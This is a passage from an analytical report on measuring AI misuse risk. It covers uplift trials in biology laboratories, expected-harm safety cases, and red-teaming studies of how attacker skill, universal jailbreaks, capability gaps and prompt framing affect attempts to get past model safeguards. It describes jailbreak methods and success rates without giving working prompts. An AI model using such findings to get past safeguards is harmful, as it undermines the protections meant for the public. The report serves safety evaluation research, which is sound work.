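A developer can avoid deciding how many insults are as bad as one weapon by reporting each level of severity separately, which lets readers apply their own judgment. Greenberg and colleagues avoid averaging by taking the worst of the three levels as an application's overall score. The meal planner therefore scores 6.30 overall, whereas the mean would have been 4.16. Mark Przybocki of NIST defends detailed reporting in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, saying that a single number is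 often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs.

Separate reporting does not help if the worst failures are too rare to appear in the sample. In the example, a random sample of a million conversations would have about a 1% chance of containing any extreme cases. A developer that found none would learn very little about such cases and would still need attackers to look for them.

The same example shows that a low rate can still mean many cases on a large product, since 10 per million amounts to 10,000 conversations a month. When YouTube introduced its Violative View Rate, the NZ Herald reported that the company would not disclose the total number of views of prohibited videos, which remained enormous because the platform was so big. The total can also grow while the rate falls. YouTube's rate was 0.63% to 0.72% at the end of 2017, about four times what it was three years later.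 If total views had more than quadrupled over those three years, views of prohibited videos would have risen.

This is a good reason to publish the number of conversations along with the rate, but the rate still has to be measured, because the 10,000 can't be calculated without it. The total is also easy to overinterpret, since nine in ten of these violations are insults and some of the people who received the fraud scripts may have been writing fiction.

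The objection that past users do not represent future attackers is harder to answer. OpenAI acknowledges that old conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, or how they behave after a new tool or a world event. Attackers may change their behaviour even faster. In the original invented example, users made 200 harmful requests in a month and the model helped with 10. Suppose someone then publishes a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and people use it for half of the next month's 200 harmful requests. The model would help with about 95 of them, more than nine times as many as before, even though the developer had measured the old rate correctly and had not changed the model.

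Regular measurement partly addresses this problem, because the next sample of traffic would probably show the increase and the developer could respond. That may be good enough for fraud or harassment, but not for weapons of mass destruction, because the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

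## The case for measuring what harmful users gain

Jailbreaks and prohibited answers cause harm only when someone uses the answers, which may contain nothing that person couldn't have found in a library. People who reason this way judge a model by its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using search engines, books or other models instead. Anthropic relied on this argument when it objected that GAO's covert test didn't include a comparison with people working without a model.

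In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure uplift routinely. They say red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have done anything with it. They add that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people can achieve with ordinary tools. The first criticism is a little too broad, since GAO's investigators continued until they had plans they could check, but the second applies to both Anthropic's bounties and GAO's test.

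The rate of violating outputs in ordinary use also doesn't measure how much those outputs help harmful users. A violating output may only paraphrase an encyclopaedia, or it may solve a problem the user had been stuck on for months.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose a person's chance of completing a task is *p*₀ using other tools and *p*₁ using those tools and the model. Uplift can mean the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, which makes it easier to compare tasks that researchers score in different ways.

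The ratio and the difference between success rates with and without a model can rank the same cases in opposite orders. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5 but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. If it raises a trained chemist's chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 points. The model would add four successes among 1,000 novices who try and 200 among 1,000 chemists. An estimate of total harm therefore needs the difference. The ratio is more useful for noticing that a new kind of person has become able to do a task.

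When *p*₀ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny. But a trial can't establish that *p*₀ is exactly zero. If none of 76 unaided people succeeded, their true chance of success could still be nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose novices have a 5% chance of success with no model and an 8% chance with either of two rival models. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing to what the other offers, even though the two together have raised the chance of success by 3 percentage points. A comparison with people who have no model avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of language models in general, not the effect of releasing one more.

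### A trial in a biology laboratory

The most informative trial so far put novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their developers' safety filters, so the trial tested how much the models could help rather than how well the filters worked.

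The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that researchers use as a laboratory tool. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift, measured as the difference between these rates, was −1.4 percentage points.

So few people succeeded that the true effect could be quite different. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the unaided rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

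The results for individual tasks are somewhat more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimate that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. The models seem to have helped modestly, but seldom enough to get anyone through to the end.

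Chatbots are poorly suited to removing some of the obstacles participants faced. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. For DNA assembly, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a novice has little chance of noticing. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

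The success rates themselves don't carry over to a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have a harder job, but might also have far longer than the study's eight weeks.

### Later models and more skilled users

The trial's models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models improve and people get better at using them. The result rules out, with reasonable confidence, a very large average benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but not from models released since.

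People who work only at a computer seem to gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with models and some with only the internet. Accuracy rose about 12 percentage points, from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

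Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts, who could search the internet but had no model. On three of the four sets of questions with expert results, novices with models outscored the experts. In a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, so time may explain some of the novices' lead.

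Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a model-only condition in every uplift study, partly to expose such gaps. This gap suggests that the novices could have gained more if they had known when to trust the model. In that case, the measured uplift would underestimate what a more practised user could gain.

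None of this shows how much experts gain, because the experts in the comparison had no model. The biosecurity review suggests that specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. An expert who starts with a higher chance of success could improve it by a small ratio and still gain more percentage points than any novice.

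Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. One of the researchers on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures. These difficulties do not justify applying the 2025 result for novices to skilled users of current models.

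### From one person's gain to expected harm

Uplift describes how the model's help affects one person who tries to do harm. A developer also needs to know how many people try and how many of them get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these quantities.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, which are arguments that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, from control cases, which are arguments that safeguards will stop people from misusing a model that has them. Clymer and colleagues write a control case for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as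 someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

In their model, the expected damage in a year is *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*. Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer estimates this damage with and without the safeguarded AI model, and the difference is the AI model's uplift.

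Safeguards reduce harm by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can use ten a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards for all 200 takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 60 days, and anyone who gives up earlier never reaches it. The developer estimates the 40 days by paying red-teamers to try to get past the safeguards, then adds time for the accounts an attacker would lose to bans. With this risk model, the developer can use the red-teamers' hours to estimate harm, which the hours alone do not measure.

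A simpler calculation multiplies the number of people with a harmful aim by the share who persist after a refusal, the share of those who get past the safeguards, and the uplift in percentage points. It then subtracts the cases that the developer or the police detect in time. The invented example in the table assumes that the model refuses everyone's first request, and compares a normal year with a year in which someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everybody.

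| Step | Normal year | Year with a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| People with a harmful aim | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those who persist after a refusal (20%) | 200 | 200 |
| Those who get past the safeguards (5%, or 100% with the jailbreak) | 10 | 200 |
| Extra completions, if each person's chance rises by 2 percentage points | 0.2 | 4 |
| Extra completions left if half are detected in time | 0.1 | 2 |

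Before detection, the model adds an average of one completed attack every five years in normal conditions and four a year once the jailbreak spreads, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. The number could be higher than four, because people who would have given up may persist when they can copy a method that works. If 60% persisted, the model would add 12 a year. The number could also be lower, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers less accurate, which reduces the uplift.

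Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar collapse, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to exceed the developer's limit, because people who started an attempt after the jailbreak appeared still needed time to finish it. A developer that could fix the flaw or restrict access within one month would stay below the limit. This depends on the harm taking a long time to carry out, and they acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or a few days.

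Their safety case also requires that the test requests resemble those attackers would make, that the red-teamers be at least as capable and well equipped as the novices they stand in for, and that the developer keep testing after release. If the red-teamers were less capable than real attackers, the 40-day estimate in the earlier example would be too high and the estimated harm too low.

### Slow trials and uncertain inputs

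Uplift trials take too long to guide most releases. The researcher who wrote for METR says the laboratory trial took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months and relying on cheaper benchmarks in between. But he accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

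Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a statistical formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would have to fit the formula to past trials, and there are few good ones. The review of published studies by Vaccaro and colleagues gives uplift ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in two Anthropic trials of planning to acquire a bioweapon.

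The trials are also too small to detect effects that could matter. In the invented example, the uplift was 2 percentage points, from 6.6% to 8.6%. Researchers would need roughly 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. A trial designed to detect a ratio of 5 could be much smaller, but it would probably miss the rise in the invented example, which is a ratio of only 1.3.

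*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a small pilot, so it forgoes statistical tests and concentrates on how people's behaviour changes when they have a model. Such descriptions can show which steps novices fail at and whether a model gets them past those steps, but they can't provide the number needed for the chain.

Even a large trial can give misleading results if the control group uses AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours or talk to one another. It adds that incentives may strongly affect performance. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools during the sessions, and only four of the 76 people in their control group admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

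The ethical limits are harder to overcome. Researchers can't ask people to build a real weapon, so they use safe tasks that resemble parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar two tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Researchers can run this check on pairs of safe tasks, but not between a safe task and the dangerous one. Paid student volunteers may also be less determined than someone who wants to kill people.

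Many of the chain's inputs are guesses, and experts guess badly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's main result, including specialists in biosecurity and virology, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest from the actual result, at 30% and 40%. The same people estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

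Errors of this kind multiply along the chain. If each of the four inputs before detection could be three times too high or too low, the invented figure of 0.2 completions a year could be anything from about 0.0025 to 16. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that doing so at every step will cause false alarms.

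The model is more trustworthy for comparisons than for estimates of total risk. The shared jailbreak multiplies the harm by 20 whether 100 people have a harmful aim or 10,000 do, provided it changes only the share who get past the safeguards. A developer can therefore learn which safeguard matters most without knowing the total risk. Developers who don't use the model still have to guess. If they release a product because experts needed 30 hours to break it, they are making an assumption about how many attackers would spend that long. Writing the assumption down at least lets other people challenge it, and some inputs can be corrected as evidence arrives. After learning the trial's result, 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters answered again, and 26 of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk while nine raised it.

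### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement about how to measure misuse is about facts that would determine the inputs to the chain. People who prioritize measuring the best attacker expect the share of harmful users who get past the safeguards to rise sharply from 5% once one expert succeeds. Whether they are right depends on how much skill improves an attacker's chances and how easily others can use an expert's skill. A single success rate also won't describe everyone with a harmful aim if the model refuses a request in one setting and grants it in another, or treats different users differently.

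Those who favour measuring ordinary use hope to learn from traffic how many people seek harmful help and how many persist after a refusal. That will work only if real misusers behave in ways that a developer can recognise. Even then, the ten people who get through in the invented example would be hidden among millions of harmless conversations. A developer would also want to know about them before releasing the model. The question of whether anyone can forecast such rare failures applies to all three views.

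## How much attacker skill changes the result

The number of harmful users who get past a model's safeguards depends partly on how much skill it takes. To measure the effect of skill, researchers have to test the same model while varying who attacks it, what the attackers know or how hard they try. Few have done this with people, and most of the evidence comes from published attacks, automated searches and language models that play the attacker.

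### Plain requests and published attacks

Someone with no skill at jailbreaking can still copy a published attack. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark measures how much this helps by how far a model's safety score, the share of its responses that are acceptable, falls under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) call this fall the resilience gap in *AILuminate Security*. Software applies every known attack on the benchmark's list to each request, so all attacks count equally.

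Across 39 models, the average share of acceptable responses fell from 79.89% on plain requests to 60.07% under attack, and the share of violating responses roughly doubled. According to MLCommons, every model did worse under attack. All 39 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results don't cover closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Attacks made the least difference on sexual content, where models were already weakest. A jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model would have answered anyway. Models gave violating responses to about 41% of plain requests for sexual content, and attacks added only 6 points. On hate speech, the best defended topic, models gave violating responses to 11% of plain requests, and attacks added 26 points.

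Attackers also have to choose the right attack. Two of the attacks had a large effect on average, while another had almost none. All but one lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but nearly all also left some model with a better score than on plain requests. In a smaller test of five models that accept images, one attack always worked on one model and never on another. An attacker who knows which attack works on which model would do much better than the average result, while one who chooses badly might do worse than with a plain request.

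Grading errors make the size of the gap uncertain. At the error rates MLCommons reports for its grader, a true violation rate of about 19% under attack would produce the benchmark's reported 40%. The grader flagged only 20% of responses to plain requests, which is less than its false-alarm rate under attack, so it must raise fewer false alarms on plain requests. Part of the gap may therefore reflect extra false alarms under attack. Goel and colleagues consider the grader consistent enough to sort models into five grades, but not accurate enough for a finished benchmark. MLCommons planned to release the finished version in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed the draft.

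### An expert's choices and random ones

FAR.AI's leaderboard isolates the effect of skill better, because an expert and a random search drew on the same set of attacks and tried them on the same closed models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known attacks into 67 building blocks, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500, favouring blocks that had worked well before.

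The researchers tested these combinations in the summer of 2026 on 360 requests, divided equally among five domains of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and dropped those that failed on more than half.

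| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 combinations | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues say that the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as the random search on the two weaker models. The expert also tried half as many combinations, so the advantage per attempt was larger. Each combination the expert chose was about 12 times as likely to work as a random one on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

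Skill has surprisingly little effect on whether an attacker eventually succeeds. Someone who tries 50 random combinations on Grok 4.5, each with a 6.3% chance of working, has a 96% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance is 60% after 50 combinations and 97% after 200. FAR.AI estimates that skill could save this attacker at most $58 on one model and $278 on the other. However, testing 200 combinations on eight requests each takes 1,600 queries, and a company that watches for such behaviour might ban the account first.

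Even random search depended on expert skill, because it used software built by FAR.AI's experts, who had adapted public attacks because companies tend to block exact copies. The $58 is what an attack would cost someone who already had that software. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a simple web search, but would still have to adapt and combine them.

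Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since none of the expert's 500 choices was one, the true success rate for such choices could still be as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The rules also limited the expert, who had to spread the choices evenly over 23 main types of attack, use the same list for every model, and could not adjust an attack after seeing a model's response. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target because they cost much more to run, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Anthropic's bounty hunters, who did find universal jailbreaks in strong systems, could adapt their attacks as they went.

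The same restrictions may explain why the expert and the random search succeeded on much the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the correlation between their success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of known weaknesses but did not find new kinds. An expert who could invent attacks might have found new kinds.

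Protection can also differ sharply between topics on one model. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, even though the newer model did no better overall in the other four domains. The zero may be too low. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of real successes overall and about a third in biology. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, but the true number for Grok 4.5 could well be above zero. False alarms were much rarer, at 2.3%, so the high counts in the table are unlikely to be grading errors.

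### Testers with different experience

A direct test of skill would give novices and experts the same model and the same task. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports an early attempt. Researchers recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, screened them for experience and sorted them into groups that included novices and experts. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to write or improve their jailbreaks. This design can separate the effect of experience from the effect of the tool, which is useful because a good tool might make up for much of what a novice lacks.

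The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar comparison on current models. The researchers also deliberately recruited a more varied group than the dedicated jailbreakers who share their work online, so their experts may have been much less skilled than those at AISI or FAR.AI.

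*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the most capable language models attack about as well as experienced human red-teamers. Automated searches find strange-looking inputs that human testers often overlook. But people have discovered strategies that automated methods did not produce on their own, and some of these worked well on many models once they were known.

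The use of models as attackers makes it harder to say who counts as a "novice". A person who can't write a jailbreak may still have a good deal of skill available if they can run a capable model as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found it easy to remove the refusals of open-weight models, which would then attack other models on request.

### The capability gap

When attacker and target are both language models, researchers can measure them on the same scale. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts to get help with each of 50 harmful requests, using automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. The success rate for a pairing is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once with its best method. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that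 covers many academic subjects.

For most targets, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. Attackers that are much less capable than the target nearly always fail, those that are much more capable nearly always succeed, and most of the change happens in between. To fit the curve, Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score *x* to log-odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The capability gap, *δ*, is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The median curve across targets is then

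success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.73*δ* − 0.79))).

An attacker with the same exam score as its target has a gap of 0 and succeeds on about 31% of requests. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 increases the success rate by 41 percentage points, to 72%. The same increase adds only about 1 point when the gap starts at −3 and about 5 points when it starts at 2. Extra skill therefore helps most when the attacker and target are fairly evenly matched.

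Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to predict how well human testers will do against future models. They assume a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. Their formula gives that tester a success rate of about 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that scores the same as the tester, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They expect human red-teaming to become much less effective once models surpass human ability.

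There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. All the attackers in the study were language models, and an exam score is a poor measure of a person's talent for jailbreaking. The attackers' success tracked their scores in social sciences such as psychology most closely, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request. They also found that better attack methods let the same attacker succeed against more capable targets, so a new method could offset some of the predicted decline.

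Exam scores are also a poor measure of how well a target is defended. Four early models in Meta's Llama family were much harder to break than their scores would predict, perhaps because of their safety training. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagship models of 2026, were easier to break than expected, and a random search of fixed attacks broke both with little effort. Capability was also a poor guide to robustness in AISI's competition with human attackers. The S shape may still usefully describe how attacker skill affects success against a given model, but the skill needed depends heavily on how much work the developer has put into safeguards.

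### What testers are told

Two groups of testers may also get different results because their organisers gave them different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were a single line and others were several hundred words, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Anthropic's 2022 exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a particular risk and listed its subcategories.

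Feffer and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by rewriting the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave them 45 sets. One language model wrote and refined 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried these on five open-weight models. Another language model graded the responses, of which 20,812 were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
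|---|---|
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

More precise instructions did not always make attacks more successful. On one well-guarded target, GLM-5.2, attacks written from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% when the instructions named a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues think the narrower requests triggered the model's refusals. Across the experiment, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

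The results for examples and definitions are the least certain because these features came with the original five sets of instructions. As Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, something else about those five sets could explain the differences. No people took part, and an experienced red-teamer might ignore unhelpful instructions that a language model would follow. Even so, researchers who compare novices with experts should give both groups the same instructions and publish them. Worked examples could teach novices some of what experts already know, which would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is among real attackers.

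### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbroken model may answer a question badly, which matters most to people who can't spot the errors. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Checking whether instructions for a weapon would work is hard, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them. In some tests they instructed or trained a model to refuse the whole subject. In others they reworded maths problems to be about harmful things, such as bombs, to trigger refusals from the model's own safety training. They kept only the reworded problems that the model could still solve when they replaced the harmful things with harmless ones, such as unicorns.

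They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

jailbreak tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀,

where *A*₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and *A*₁ is its accuracy when jailbroken, leaving out the questions it still refused. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, which differed enormously. Some cost the model almost nothing, but one removed up to 92% of its accuracy on maths problems. Applied to the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the formula gives a tax of about 34% for one and 56% for the other.

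Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five of the company's models. On five sets of multiple-choice science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The more capable models were better at understanding complicated jailbreaks and still had enough capacity left to answer the question.

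Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on three models that Anthropic protects with its filters. The best was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, which got past the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The next best got past the filters 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some complicated jailbreaks also worked fairly often, but they reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the others almost never got past the filters. On these models, attackers without the best method were usually either blocked or given worse answers.

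Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make a model much less useful. This is sensible when planning for attackers with the best methods, but their averages may overstate the accuracy a novice would get. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the questions to the model and reported the one with the highest accuracy. They could identify it because they had the correct answers, which a novice with a real question would not have. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so a novice would have trouble guessing which to use.

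Small losses can also add up over a long task. Suppose a plan requires ten correct answers, and an unrestricted model gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and the attacker can't correct them, the chance of ten correct answers is about 35%. With a tax of 7.7% it falls to about 16%, and with a tax of 33.1% to 0.6%. In real tasks attackers can catch some errors, but these tasks also tend to involve more reasoning than an exam question. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test in which the model acted as an agent, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6.

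### Where skill makes the difference

Skill matters least on topics with weak safeguards, where AISI's experts sometimes needed only about ten minutes to get past them. A novice would presumably take longer, but could make up for a lack of skill by trying repeatedly, as the random search did on Grok 4.5. Similarly, Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers that were better at judging their own attempts had a higher success rate when only the most promising attempt counted, but almost the same rate when all 25 counted. A developer who limits the number of attempts, for example by banning accounts quickly, therefore makes skill more important.

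Skill matters most where safeguards stop the attacks that ordinary attackers would think of. An experienced red-teamer tried 500 combinations of known attacks on Claude Fable 5, and all of them failed, yet AISI's technique got past the filters on three earlier Claude models almost every time. The comparison is inexact because the models differ, but it suggests that even a competent attacker may fail against safeguards that the best attackers can defeat.

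The share of harmful users who get past the safeguards (5% in the invented example of expected harm) therefore needs a separate estimate for each topic and model. It depends mostly on how long people keep trying when a topic is weakly defended, and on whether someone skilled has built a jailbreak that others can use when it is well defended. A test with novices on a well-defended topic might find no failures until such a jailbreak appears.

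Attackers can also avoid the need for skill by switching models. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help. A novice who fails with Claude Fable 5 could turn to Grok 4.5, and would lose only the help that Claude Fable 5 could have given and Grok 4.5 can't. For tasks that both models do about equally well, strong safeguards on one may do little to reduce total harm.

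## How refusal and helpfulness vary with context and user

Even a user with no jailbreaking skill may get a different answer from the same model by changing the task, the language or the product. A refusal rate such as 95% therefore describes only one set of requests, sent in one setting by one kind of user, and the same model can do much better or worse elsewhere.

### Harmful text inside a harmless task

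Some of the widest differences appear when a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to do something routine with it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a small model without safety training write such texts. They kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation software flagged and paired each with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or polishing. Nine models each produced 12,213 responses, and the same software classified every response as harmful or not.

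On average across the nine models, 51.2% of the translations were harmful, compared with 40.0% of the summaries and 7.1% of the posts that models wrote on a text's general topic. The subject of the text mattered at least as much. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful responses 38.9% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time when the text contained graphic violence and about 7% of the time when it contained instructions for self-harm.

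Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2's rate was 35.5%, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo's was 21.7%. Llama 3, a small model that anyone can download, had the lowest rate at 4.3%.

These numbers are an unreliable measure of actual harm. A faithful translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the software will tend to flag it regardless of why the reader wants it. The software also agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time. Chu and colleagues argue that a professional translator would refuse such work, but historians and content moderators need translations of extremist material, and the models had no information about who was asking. The harmful translations also drew almost entirely on text the user had supplied, so the model added little except for readers who know only the language it was translated into.

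When Chu and colleagues told models to check a hateful text for safety before translating it, harmful output fell substantially. The models could apparently recognize many of these texts as unsafe, but did not do so by default when the task looked routine.

### Purpose, language, product and tools

A model that refuses a request can answer it once the user states a purpose. PBS reported in 2025 that ChatGPT did this in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose researchers used an account for an invented 13-year-old. Answering is often right when the stated purpose is true, since a nurse has good reason to ask which dose of a drug is dangerous. But the model usually can't check, so if it answers nurses, it will also answer people who falsely claim to be nurses.

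Earlier messages in a conversation affect both whether a model helps and how well. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces, which is how people often provide it.

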